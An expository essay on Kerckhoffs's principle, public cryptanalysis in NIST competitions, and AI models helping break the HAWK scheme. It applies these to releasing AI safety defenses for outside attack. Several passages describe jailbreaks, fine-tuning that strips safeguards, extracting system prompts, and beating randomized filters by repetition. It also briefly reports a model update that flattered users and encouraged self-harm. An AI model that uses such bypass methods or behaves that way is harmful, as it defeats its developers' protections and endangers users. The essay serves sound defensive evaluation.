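# Kerckhoffs's Principle and Public Cryptanalysis as a Model for Releasing AI Safety Defenses

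## What is Kerckhoffs's principle, and what does it mean to release an AI defense for attack?

Kerckhoffs's principle is the rule in cryptography that a cipher must stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a short secret that the sender and receiver share and can replace. Following this rule, cryptographers publish their ciphers, invite everyone to attack them, and trust the ones that survive. Some AI safety researchers want to treat the defenses in AI models the same way, by releasing a defended model and letting outsiders try to break it.

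The rule comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris. His article *La cryptographie militaire*, published in a French military journal in January 1883, listed six requirements for an army's cipher. The cipher had to be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically. It had to work over the telegraph, be easy to use, and be portable and need only one operator. Officers had to be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will. The remaining requirement, for which Kerckhoffs became known, was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.

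Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean the secrecy of tables, code dictionaries and machines; the key could stay secret. The French army relied on a code dictionary at the time. Kerckhoffs argued that once too many people held a secret system, any engagement involving one of them could compromise it, even if every clerk was loyal. Fear of this kept ciphers with the top commanders, although lower-ranking officers needed them too. He wanted the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighboring countries were welcome to copy.

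He also distrusted ciphers that nobody had seriously attacked. He reported that during the Russo-Turkish war, an enciphered dispatch reached the ministry while the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try without it, and the officer had the text in a few hours. Kerckhoffs blamed the army's misplaced confidence partly on the lack of serious work on deciphering. He defended exposing the weakness in print on the grounds that foreign enemies could one day exploit it easily.

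In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon stated the principle in words cryptographers still quote: "the enemy knows the system being used". He needed this assumption to keep the mathematics tractable, and he expected readers to call it unrealistic because codebreakers often do not know which system they face. Shannon answered that this uncertainty can be treated as part of the key by assigning a probability to each system the sender might have chosen. He added that the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and that it is realistic in the long run because the users of any system must expect someone to discover how it works.

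### One small cipher

The shift cipher shows the parts. Number the letters of the alphabet from 0 to 25, write *m* for a letter of the message and *c* for the letter that replaces it, and pick a key *k* between 0 and 25. Then

c = (m + k) mod 26, and m = (c − k) mod 26,

where "mod 26" means that the count wraps round from z to a. The formula is the algorithm. With the key 3, "attack" becomes DWWDFN; with the key 5 it becomes FYYFHP. Julius Caesar always shifted by three places, so his cipher had no key at all, and anyone who learned the method could read all his letters.

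Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break such schemes, and this one is easy to break. Someone who intercepts DWWDFN and knows the method can try all 26 keys and keep the one that yields a word. The textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (2023) concludes that a cipher needs far too many keys for anyone to try them all, but warns that a large number of keys is not enough. If the cipher replaces the alphabet with a scrambled one, there are 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, but the cipher is still weak because each letter always gets the same replacement, which then appears as often as the letter did. Kerckhoffs explained how to read such messages by looking for the most common symbol, which in French usually stands for *e*. Shannon later calculated that about 30 letters of intercepted English are enough, in principle, to leave only one solution.

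These ciphers were weak before they were published, and publication let people discover the weaknesses. A cipher can also follow Kerckhoffs's principle and still be weak. The shift cipher keeps its only secret in the key, as the principle requires, but it is easy to break. Kerckhoffs himself conceded that a system meeting all his conditions could never be mathematically unbreakable. Shannon later showed that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, which generally makes the key too long for an officer to memorize.

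### Why the secret belongs in the key

Much of the case for the principle is practical. According to *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, two people can keep a random 100-bit key secret far more easily than a program thousands of times larger. An insider can leak the program, and an outsider with a copy can reverse-engineer it. If a key leaks, its users can choose another, but replacing an algorithm requires new software on every machine. A company can also give every employee the same program and each pair of correspondents its own key.

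Kerckhoffs thought it essential to be able to change keys, but he called this a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on in the confusion of a long campaign. Still, an army that struggles to change a key word is unlikely to find it easier to recall every copy of its code dictionary.

Review is another reason to make a design public, and probably the one that matters most for AI. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder extended Kerckhoffs's principle from ciphers to computer systems in general in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their open-design rule says that the design of a protection mechanism should not be secret. Protection should instead depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard. Levchenko (2017) was still presenting the rule to computer security students in *Principles* four decades later. Separating the mechanism from the key lets many reviewers examine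 the mechanism without endangering what it protects, and lets skeptical users check it for themselves. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

Outside review is useful because designers are poor judges of their own work. Good ciphers are very hard to build, and cryptographers trust one much more after outside experts have studied it for a long time and found no flaws. Public competitions for choosing encryption standards are an organized way to get this review.

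Kerckhoffs required a design that would stay secure even if the enemy captured it, and an army can build such a cipher while still keeping the design secret. According to the textbook, cryptographers today read the principle as a demand for publication as well. An AI company could test its defenses against attackers who know everything about them and still publish nothing. The 1883 requirement alone therefore doesn't justify releasing defenses, and the argument for release also needs the case for outside review.

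The principle also leaves room for some secrecy. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025), a paper on what AI developers can learn from the security community's experience with openness, grants that hiding a well-built system may make it harder to attack, because attackers first have to work out what it is. Saltzer and Schroeder noted a similar view among people used to military security, who accepted that a mechanism must not depend on attackers' ignorance but would still have kept its design secret to make an attack harder and more likely to be detected. The principle does rule out relying on secrecy. If secrecy is the main protection, that protection ends when the design leaks, and the owner may not know when that happens.

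### Defenses in AI models, and two ways to attack them

A safety defense is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, for instance with a weapon or a cyberattack. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers adjusted by training, called weights, and a much smaller program that runs them. Developers can put a defense into the weights or around them.

Refusal training shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines similar ones, but the model may still contain the dangerous knowledge. To keep such knowledge out of the model, developers leave the relevant texts out of the training data, or train the finished model until it can no longer answer questions on the subject. The model then has little dangerous information to give even if it complies with a request. Some developers also try to make either defense tamper-resistant, meaning it should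 survive later changes to the weights. Filters are usually separate programs, often smaller models, that read the user's request or the draft answer and block what looks harmful.

How useful a defense is depends on who runs the model. When a company hosts its model, the weights stay on its own servers and users only exchange text with the model. The company can run filters, watch for suspicious use, close accounts and repair a flaw overnight. With open weights, anyone can download the model, run it and alter it. A filter works only for users who choose to switch it on, so the defense has to be in the weights. Nobody can recall downloaded copies, so a repair reaches only users who choose to install it.

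The attacks divide along similar lines. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. The attacker changes only the text, so jailbreaks apply to both hosted and open-weight models. In malicious fine-tuning, the attacker trains the released weights further on harmful examples until the defense is gone. This normally requires access to the weights, although companies that let customers fine-tune a hosted model make a more limited version of this attack possible.

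Kerckhoffs told designers to plan for an enemy who has the entire system but not the key. An attacker with open weights also has the entire system, but it is not obvious that a defended model has a key to keep secret.

### From ciphers to machine learning

Machine-learning researchers applied the principle to a different problem, adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. For example, slight changes to a photograph can make a classifier mislabel it without altering what the photograph shows.

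In the keynote talk *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) applied each of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles to machine learning. On open design, he argued that hiding a model does little to protect it. An insider can leak the model, or someone can recover it from a device that runs it. An attacker without a copy can still send the model well-chosen queries, train a substitute on its answers, and search the substitute for weaknesses. Different models tend to share errors, so inputs that fool the substitute will often fool the original.

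A few months later, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye, Papernot and colleagues (2019) made this a rule for evaluating defenses. Researchers kept proposing defenses, and others usually soon showed that the evaluations of those defenses were wrong or incomplete. Carlini and colleagues cited Kerckhoffs and told researchers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defense works. They thought it unreasonable to expect a defense algorithm to stay secret, even when the attacker can only send queries. They allowed the defender to keep a small secret, under conditions similar to those for a cryptographic key.

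An attacker who knows the defense will design an attack around it, called an adaptive attack. Carlini and colleagues considered tests without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use, because existing attacks were tuned against existing defenses. Their standard example is gradient masking. Many attacks follow the model's gradients, which indicate how to change an input to increase the model's error. Some defenses do little more than make the gradients uninformative. Gradient-based attacks then fail and the defense looks strong, but all the harmful inputs still exist. An attacker who understands this can find them through queries, or by attacking another model and transferring the results.

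Assuming the attacker has full knowledge also gives the more useful result, because a defense that holds against that attacker will also hold against one who knows less, but not necessarily the other way around.

### What a release for attack contains

Carlini and colleagues asked researchers to go beyond an assumption about the attacker and publish their defended models and code, so that others could find the mistakes that careful authors miss. Applied to safety defenses, their advice gives a fair list of what a release for attack should contain.

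The main part of the release is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights at one point in training. It should be the checkpoint the developers tested, because attacks on a different one reveal little about the published results. Many outsiders could not afford to train their own. The code matters because a paper rarely has room for every detail of a defense. Carlini and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of defenses from a single 2018 conference, in which rebuilding the defenses took five times longer than testing the rebuilt versions. They also suggest including a simple script that runs the whole defense with one command.

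The release also includes an undefended model that is otherwise as close as possible to the defended one. Attackers can use it to check their attacks. If an attack fails on the undefended model too, the attacker has probably made an error, and the attack's failure against the defended model is not evidence that the defense is strong. For safety defenses, the comparison also shows which dangerous questions the model could answer without the defense. A model that could never answer them would pass any test of its defense, even if the defense did nothing.

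Finally, the developers have to state what they claim and which attackers the claim covers. A threat model sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a security claim is often either impossible or trivial to refute. "This model is safe" is such a claim. A claim that anyone could try to disprove might be, with invented figures, that an attacker with the weights, the code, 10,000 harmful examples and a day on eight processors cannot raise the model's score on a named test of dangerous knowledge above chance.

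Carlini and colleagues wrote mainly about image classifiers, and releasing a classifier that mistakes one animal for another does no harm. The comparison with ciphers is weaker for language model safety defenses, in four ways. First, everything about a cipher except its key can be public, but it is unclear which part of a defended model, if any, may stay secret in the same way. Second, cryptographers can define a break exactly, but "harmful help" comes in degrees and people disagree about where it starts. Third, cryptographers rate a cipher by the work the best attack requires, and rating a defense that way requires first deciding how much data, computation and time the attacker gets. Fourth, breaking a new cipher that no one uses yet exposes no messages, but an attacker who breaks a released model may then have a working model that gives the help its developers meant to prevent.

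## How does public attack decide which ciphers to trust?

Much of the outside review in cryptography happens in competitions held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that sets federal encryption standards. Designers submit schemes, NIST publishes them, and anyone may try to break them. Years later, NIST standardizes one or more of the schemes that no one has broken.

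The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), now the most widely used cipher in which both sides share a key, came out of such a competition. NIST invited designs in 1997 and accepted fifteen. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) cites an estimate that public attacks broke about a third of them within a year. NIST cut the field to five in 1999. After another year of attacks, it chose Rijndael, a design by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and made it the standard in 2001.

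NIST's post-quantum project, which began in 2016, is a larger and more detailed example. It deals with public-key schemes, in which each user has a private key and a matching public one. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the owner of the private key can read it. In a digital signature scheme, the owner signs with the private key and anyone can check the signature with the public one. A large enough quantum computer would break the public-key schemes that most of the internet relied on, so NIST wanted replacements that would withstand one.

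### From the call to the standard

NIST starts by telling designers, in a call for submissions, what their schemes have to withstand. In 2016 it required each team to name the security property its scheme was meant to have. For a signature scheme, the property is usually that nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many genuine ones. NIST said it would consider attacks that used as many as 2⁶⁴ signatures. It also required that breaking a scheme take at least as much work as searching for a 128-bit AES key. Designers and attackers therefore knew fairly well beforehand what would count as a break.

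NIST received 82 submissions in 2017 and then published the 69 that were complete. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*, the web page for a later competition, gives outsiders the specifications and a downloadable archive for every active candidate. NIST also promises to post all relevant comments in full.

By the end of NIST's first round, in January 2019, researchers had broken 21 of the 69 submissions. One attack forged signatures in the scheme WalnutDSA in under a second. Another quickly recovered messages encrypted with the scheme Guess Again. After an attack on the signature scheme Picnic, its designers changed it, and NIST still took the new version into the second round.

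NIST narrowed the field to 26 candidates for that round, some of them mergers of earlier submissions. In July 2022, after a third round, it picked four schemes to standardize and kept four more for further study. It published the first standards in August 2024, eight years after the call. NIST's *HQC Announced as a 4th Round Selection* lists the remaining steps for an encryption scheme chosen later: a draft standard, a public comment period, and a final version about two years after selection.

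A separate competition for more signature schemes worked the same way. According to NIST slides (2025), the 2022 call drew 50 submissions, of which NIST accepted 40 and kept 14 for a second round. During that round, Liu's *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* (2025) encouraged NIST's public forum to keep attacking the schemes and to look for errors in their specifications and security proofs. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) named the nine schemes that advanced to a third round.

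The attacks are public, but NIST's reasoning is less so. *Status Report on the Second Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Moody, Alagic and colleagues, 2026) says NIST chose the nine schemes based on public feedback and internal reviews. Bernstein complains that in 2019 NIST dropped 17 unbroken post-quantum submissions without explaining how it chose them.

### Why people attack, and how they measure a safety margin

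Many attackers come from rival teams, who already know the mathematics and benefit when a competitor drops out. Jintai Ding, who co-designed the signature scheme Rainbow, and his colleagues broke LUOV, a rival scheme that Ward Beullens had helped design. Beullens later broke Rainbow, recovering a secret key in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. Both men now belong to the team behind UOV, a candidate in the current signature competition. NIST staff also attack submissions, and three staff members broke one called pqsigRM.

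Researchers can also publish a good attack. Beullens presented his at Crypto, and the attack that ended the encryption scheme SIKE appeared at Eurocrypt. Both are among the field's main conferences. Attackers can sometimes win money too. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes a contest in 2023 and 2024 in which a research institute in the United Arab Emirates offered $10,000 for solving each of the harder instances of a code-based encryption scheme. Saarinen solved five of them with AI assistance two years after the contest closed, and estimated that they would have earned $50,000.

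An attacker can also publish something useful without breaking the scheme. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles each block of a message in ten rounds, each applying the same basic operation. Cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how many their methods can handle. The best published attacks reach seven rounds, which leaves a margin of three. If someone reached eight, users would have a warning and probably time to replace the cipher.

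Even the attacks on seven rounds are far from practical. They use chosen plaintexts, which are messages that the attacker picks and gets back encrypted under the secret key. The recently improved attack needs about 2¹⁰⁵ of these, or 4 × 10³¹, which would take over a quadrillion years to collect at a billion a second. Cryptographers study it anyway because the resources it needs show how far attackers still are from breaking the full cipher.

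Many public-key schemes have no rounds to remove, so their designers publish small versions instead. An attack on a small version may finish in hours, so other people can confirm that it works and use the amount of computation it took to help estimate how much an attack on the full-size version would need. Both methods measure the security margin against known techniques, so neither gives much warning of a wholly new one.

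### How often the survivors fail

Bernstein checked which of the 69 post-quantum submissions had been broken by November 2023. He counted a submission as broken if someone had publicly shown that its smallest proposed version was easier to break than AES with a 128-bit key, which was NIST's minimum. He considered only the original 2017 designs, ignoring later repairs and programming errors. If it was unclear how many computing resources an attack required, he counted the submission as unbroken.

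| Group of submissions | Number | Known to be broken | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All complete submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken after round 1 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Unbroken, and chosen by NIST for round 2 | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken, but dropped by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

The 28 are original submissions, some of which later merged, leaving fewer candidates. The percentages are lower bounds on the true failure rates because of how Bernstein treated doubtful cases. "Broken" covers a wide range here. For about 20 of the 33, researchers demonstrated an attack or described one so fast that a demonstration was hardly necessary. At the other extreme, the encryption scheme EMBLEM missed the minimum by an estimated factor of 2⁷, or 128, and nobody could have carried out the attack in practice.

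Bernstein compared the first three figures with an optimist's expectation that at least 90% of the schemes in each group would be secure. None of the three groups came close to 90%. If each of NIST's 28 choices had independently had a 10% chance of failing, the probability of ten or more failures would have been about 1 in 4,000.

Public attack improved the odds of picking a secure scheme. About half of the 2017 submissions later failed, compared with a quarter of those that survived the first round. That rate was still far too high for a system that protects bank transfers, which explains why NIST ran several more rounds. None of the four schemes it chose in 2022 was on Bernstein's list of broken ones, but he warns that any process that skips broken schemes will look perfect on the day of the choice, because the later attacks haven't happened yet.

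Surprisingly, 36% of NIST's choices failed, compared with 25% of the pool it chose from. Bernstein calculated that a random choice would have done this badly less than 1% of the time, but his calculation assumes that schemes fail independently, which he concedes they don't. Four of the ten failures were closely related designs broken by the same attack, and another two were broken together, so the ten failures amount to about six separate events. With so few events, the difference in failure rates is weak evidence that NIST chose badly.

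If the difference is real, it has at least two possible explanations. NIST may have favored fast schemes, which may have smaller security margins, or attackers may have concentrated on the schemes NIST kept, so that the dropped ones look safer only because fewer people have examined them. Bernstein considers both possible, but he notes against the second that some dropped schemes closely resemble chosen ones and were exposed to the same attacks. There is a small piece of evidence for the second explanation. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) reproduces the summary of a benchmark in which AI models found a previously unknown error in the security proof of KINDI, one of the dropped submissions. An error in a proof isn't a break, but somebody would probably have found it sooner in a leading candidate.

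Bernstein is not a neutral observer, because he had his own submissions in the competition and has gone to court over NIST's records of it. But the attacks are public and he explains how he classified each one, so anyone who disagrees can redo the count.

SIKE is the best example of a late failure. Its security rested on isogenies, maps between elliptic curves. It had been in the competition since 2017, and in July 2022 NIST kept it as one of the four schemes for further study. A few weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke the smallest version then proposed in about an hour on one computer, and an improved version of the attack soon took about ten minutes. Within a year, Decru and Sabrina Kunzweiler recovered a secret from the largest version in 11 seconds. Castryck and Decru were familiar with the mathematics behind SIKE, and Castryck told Quanta Magazine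 (2022) that they had killed one of their favorite systems.

### Flaws that public review misses or fails to remove

Bernstein's count leaves out some ways a competition can produce a bad standard. The earliest competition, in the 1970s, led to DES, a cipher whose designers kept their criteria secret. Its 56-bit key was short enough for a well-funded attacker to try every possible key. Outside critics easily found this problem and pointed it out, but the people in charge of the standard did not act on it, and years of official denials helped to delay stronger ciphers.

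AES had a different problem. Its mathematics was sound, but some programs that implemented it leaked keys. Fast AES programs often look up values in tables at positions that depend on the key. A processor retrieves some entries faster than others, so an attacker who measures the time can work out parts of the key. During the competition, evaluators had considered table lookups safe from such timing attacks. Attackers had spent years trying to break the cipher's mathematics, and their failure gave very little evidence of what a particular program on a particular chip would leak.

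Algorithms chosen without an open competition can turn out worse. Encryption depends on unpredictable keys, which computers get from random number generators. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included a generator called Dual EC DRBG, which came from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and relied on two fixed numbers. The following year, two researchers at Microsoft showed that whoever chose the numbers could have kept a secret that would let them predict the generator's output. NIST left the generator in the standard and did not advise against using it until 2013, after newspapers reported on leaked documents about the NSA's efforts to weaken encryption. NIST later removed it.

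The design of Dual EC DRBG was public, and outsiders found the danger within about a year. But it was already a standard by then, and no further round of review required NIST to respond to the finding or drop the generator. In 2014 an advisory committee recommended that NIST use open competitions where appropriate. For review to work, the design must be public, attackers need a reason to examine it before people depend on it, and the organizer must be willing to drop it when they find a problem.

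### HAWK and the arrival of AI attackers

In the summer of 2026, an AI model helped eliminate HAWK, a candidate in the signature competition. HAWK had entered in 2023 and passed two rounds of review. It was attractive because its signatures were short (555 bytes) and it signed quickly using only whole-number arithmetic.

HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Its designers started with a very orderly lattice and disguised it with a transformation. To recover the private key, an attacker has to find a transformation that turns the disguised lattice back into the orderly one. Cryptographers had less experience with this problem than with those behind other lattice schemes. In May, just after NIST advanced HAWK to the third round, John Preuß Mattsson posted in the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*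 (2026), quoting a statement that HAWK and one other candidate still needed "a more complete understanding of their relatively novel security assumptions".

The first serious claim against HAWK that summer turned out to be wrong. In late June, four researchers published a method that they believed could recover HAWK keys efficiently if four unproven assumptions held, though they were careful not to claim a break. Saarinen spent two days programming the method with the help of AI models and found that one of the assumptions failed. On a tiny version of HAWK, the step he tested succeeded 17 times in 2,467 attempts. When he doubled the size, it failed in all 51 attempts. He published this ten days after the original paper. Public review has to identify mistaken attacks as well as real ones, or good schemes would be rejected for no good reason.

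By then HAWK's designers already knew about a better attack, which Anthropic had shared with them in June and made public on 28 July. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The employee who supervised the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly gave advice on matters such as keeping track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One dismissed the decisive idea too early, and another found how to make it work.

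The attack uses a symmetry of HAWK's lattice. A quarter turn maps a grid of squares onto itself, and lattices in higher dimensions can have symmetries that are much harder to see. The cryptographers Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already proved that anyone who found an extra symmetry in HAWK's lattice could recover the key by solving a problem of about half the original dimension, but they knew of no way to find one. Mythos Preview found one, and *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) gives the full argument. The work of searching a lattice grows exponentially with its dimension, so halving the dimension makes the search vastly easier.

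| Version of HAWK | Earlier estimate | With the new attack | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HAWK-256, for practice attacks | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | 2²⁶, about 67 million |
| HAWK-512, proposed for use | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 2⁴², about 4 trillion |
| HAWK-1024, proposed for use | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | 2¹⁰⁶, about 8 × 10³¹ |

For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the reduction is a factor of 2⁶⁴ ÷ 2³⁸ = 2²⁶, or 67,108,864. The designers provided HAWK-256 as a target for attackers and never proposed it for real use. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reported that Anthropic's program takes about three hours and 42 minutes to recover the key on a server with 96 processor cores. The program then signs a message with that key and checks that NIST's reference software accepts the signature.

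Nobody can run the attack on the two larger versions of HAWK. The exponents of the estimated costs fell by 28% to 41%, so Anthropic's description of the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half fits the dimension better than the costs. Even so, the estimate for HAWK-512 fell from just above NIST's minimum to far below it. NIST had put that minimum at about 2¹⁴³ for AES with a 128-bit key. HAWK would count as broken by Bernstein's criterion.

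HAWK's team withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after the attack was published. According to The Hacker News, the team confirmed the attack and said that the obvious repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive. Saarinen gives the same date, and NIST now lists the scheme as withdrawn by its submitters.

How much credit the AI deserves is debatable. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University that three or four earlier attacks by other researchers had come very close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent also says that, in hindsight, only one modest step was missing. Someone would therefore probably have found the attack soon anyway. But the specialists had been close for some time, and a model supervised by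 someone outside the specialty found it first. Cong Ling, one of the researchers behind the mistaken June attack, wrote on NIST's forum that AI had outpaced his group twice, by finding the real attack and by exposing the error in theirs.

### When nobody can run the attack

Anthropic published a second result with the first, an improved attack on seven-round AES. Earlier attacks of this type store a huge table of intermediate results, then search it, and at one stage repeat the search for each of 256 possible values. Mythos Preview devised a kind of fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so one search is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some further savings the attack is 200 to 800 times faster. It still needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen plaintexts, and AES's safety margin remains three rounds.

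The model produced the main idea for the AES attack after about three days and refined it over the next few. Two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was right. Anyone can check the HAWK-256 attack by running the program and seeing whether the signature is valid, but the complete AES attack is far too large to run. Anthropic ran it in full only against a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key, and estimated how much computation the full-size attack would need from measurements of its separate parts.

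Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, assessed both results on his blog Cryptography Engineering. He called the HAWK result very meaningful because the scheme had had a real chance of becoming a standard. He wrote that it involved no fundamentally new mathematics, only well-known tools used more thoroughly, and he thought AI was particularly well suited to such work. He considered the AES result much less interesting, a modest improvement on a 2013 attack, and was not certain that the speedup would survive if someone worked out every detail.

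Green's main concern was that someone has to check the results models produce. Models can produce real results, but they are much better at producing results that only look real. A process that depends on public attack could end up with more claimed attacks than its experts have time to read. Machine-checkable proofs would help, though a person still has to check that the computer proved the right statement.

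### What survival is evidence of

Cryptographers cannot prove that a practical cipher is unbreakable, so they rely on the failure of skilled people to break it. Bernstein's numbers give a rough idea of how much that is worth. Let *q* be the share of submitted schemes that have a flaw, and *d* the chance that one round of attacks finds a flaw where there is one. The chance that a scheme is flawed even though it has survived *n* rounds is

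q(1 − d)ⁿ / [q(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − q].

The first round exposed 21 of the 33 submissions known by 2023 to be flawed, so *q* = 33/69 and *d* = 21/33. With these values, the formula gives the 25% in Bernstein's table after one round. If each later round were equally effective, the figure would fall to about 11% after the second and 4% after the third, but never to zero. The real decline is probably slower, because attackers find the easy flaws first, and the calculation ignores flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

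In this formula, if nobody attacks a scheme, *d* is zero and the chance of a flaw stays the same, however old the scheme is. AES is trusted because capable people have attacked it for more than 25 years and recorded how far they got. HAWK had been attacked for much less time and was based on a newer problem, and the last few attempts had been getting closer to breaking it.

AI may raise *d* considerably, at least for attacks that combine known methods. The benchmark that exposed the error in KINDI's proof also included schemes with no known practical break, and each of the five models tested broke between six and twelve of these at full strength. Green expects public-key schemes to be more vulnerable to AI than ciphers like AES, whose structure is deliberately messy, and he thinks the timing is fortunate because NIST is still choosing replacements. Anthropic is more worried about the many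 ciphers already in use that have had too little scrutiny, and has started to examine some of them.

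## What plays the part of the key in an AI defense?

Kerckhoffs's principle allows the defender one secret, the key. AI companies keep many things secret, including the weights of their hosted models, the rules in their filters and the questions in their tests. Whether any of these can serve as a key depends on what properties a key must have.

Carlini and colleagues allow the defender a small secret but require a justification for keeping it. They add that a legitimate secret is generally easy to replace, meaning that an efficient procedure can produce a new one if the old one leaks. It is also generally impossible to extract, meaning that an attacker who queries the system learns nothing about the secret from the answers. A cipher key meets all these conditions. A computer can generate a new key almost instantly, and an attacker could watch a good cipher at work for years without learning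 the key.

A new random choice for every input can also serve as the key, because attackers cannot know it in advance. Such a defense follows Kerckhoffs's principle as long as attackers know the distribution of the choices. A fixed set of random numbers that the defense adds to every output does not work as a key, because attackers can find the numbers by subtracting the normal output from the defended one. If a classifier would normally give a photograph a score of 0.70 and the defended version gives it 0.83, the secret number is 0.13.

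### Four secrets that AI companies keep

Applied to language models, these conditions give roughly the following results, though several of the entries are matters of judgment.

| Secret | Can the defender keep it? | Can the defender replace it? | Does it withstand queries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher key | Yes | Yes, at once | Yes |
| Hosted weights | Perhaps | No | Only partly |
| Filter rules | For a while | Only partly | No |
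| System prompt | Not for long | Only partly | No |
| Withheld test questions | Yes, if few people handle them | Yes, at some cost | Mostly |

A company that hosts its model has good reasons to guard the weights and a fair chance of succeeding. But the weights are an enormous file that many machines need, and training a new model takes a lot of time and money. Replacing a stolen model would not help much anyway, because the stolen copy would still work, whereas a stolen army key can't open messages sent after the army changes its key. Queries also reveal something about the weights, although a substitute trained on the answers normally only approximates the original.

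Hosting does let a company replace a model that behaves badly. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) give the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. This is an advantage when a defense is faulty, but it doesn't help when a secret has leaked.

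The passwords and encryption keys that protect the company's servers meet every condition for a true key. But they control who can copy the weights, and someone who attacks a hosted model with a jailbreak doesn't need a copy, because ordinary access is enough.

Filter rules are easier to change than weights, but a new set has to block the same harmful requests as the old one, so it will probably resemble it. A new cipher key is unrelated to the previous one. Filters also leak information in normal use, because each time a filter blocks one request and allows another, the attacker learns a little more about what it blocks.

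A company could use fresh randomness as the key, for instance by choosing at random which of several filters to run on each request. This would be a legitimate secret but might be a weak defense. Suppose the filters block a certain harmful request nine times out of ten, independently on each attempt. An attacker who sends it 22 times then has a 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90% chance of getting through at least once. The company would have to notice the repeated attempts and close the account.

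A system prompt is a set of instructions, such as which subjects to avoid, that the company places before the user's text. The company can rewrite it in minutes, but the new prompt has to express much the same policy. The model processes the prompt together with the user's message, so it can repeat the prompt if a user finds the right way to ask. Even if it never does, a patient user can infer much of the prompt from what the model will and won't discuss.

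Withheld test questions fit the role of the key best. Evaluators keep them secret so that developers cannot train their models on them, and few people need to see them. Writing new questions takes expert time, but evaluators who draw each test at random from a large pool can easily replace a leaked test, as long as the pool stays secret. A developer who sees only the final score learns little about the questions, unless the evaluators let it submit hundreds of slightly different models and compare the scores. The main difficulty is that testing a hosted model usually means sending the questions to the company that owns it. If the model's weights are open, evaluators can run it on their own machines.

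Withheld test questions come close to qualifying as a key, but keeping them secret protects a measurement of the model rather than the model itself. Stealing a cipher key lets someone read the messages, while stealing the test questions brings them no closer to getting harmful help. The defense itself could not safely depend on keeping any of the four candidates secret.

### When the attacker has the whole machine

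With open weights, little of this remains secret, and nothing plays the part of the key. The weights are public, and users can leave out the system prompt and the filters. Fresh randomness also stops working, because attackers who run the model themselves can fix the random choices. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the attack sufficiently burdensome.

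Ordinary ciphers are designed for attackers who intercept an encrypted message but don't have the computer that decrypts it. But a streaming service has to decrypt films on its customers' phones, and some customers want the key. White-box cryptography tries to protect a key inside software that the attacker fully controls. The attacker can read the program, inspect the memory at every step, change any value while the program runs and cut off its source of random numbers.

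Chow and colleagues proposed the first white-box designs in the early 2000s. They built the key into a network of lookup tables and scrambled the values that pass from one table to the next. If *op* is one step of the cipher, with its part of the key included, the program contains only the table

T(x) = g(op(f⁻¹(x))).

*f* is the scrambling that the previous table applied, so T first undoes it. T then performs the step and applies a new scrambling, *g*, which the next table will undo. The program never stores *op*, *f* or *g* separately, and a single table on its own should look random. The shift cipher is too simple for this, because it has only one step and its output cannot stay scrambled. Anyone who looks up "a" in the table and finds D knows that the key is 3. A cipher such as AES has many steps, so its tables can scramble the values passed between them.

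Other researchers broke these designs and their successors, sometimes within months and sometimes after years. In 2016, Bos and colleagues published an attack that doesn't require understanding the program. The attacker runs it many times and records the values it computes, then guesses a small part of the key and calculates what some intermediate value should have been in each run. If the guess is right, these predictions tend to correlate with some of the recorded values, even though those values are scrambled.

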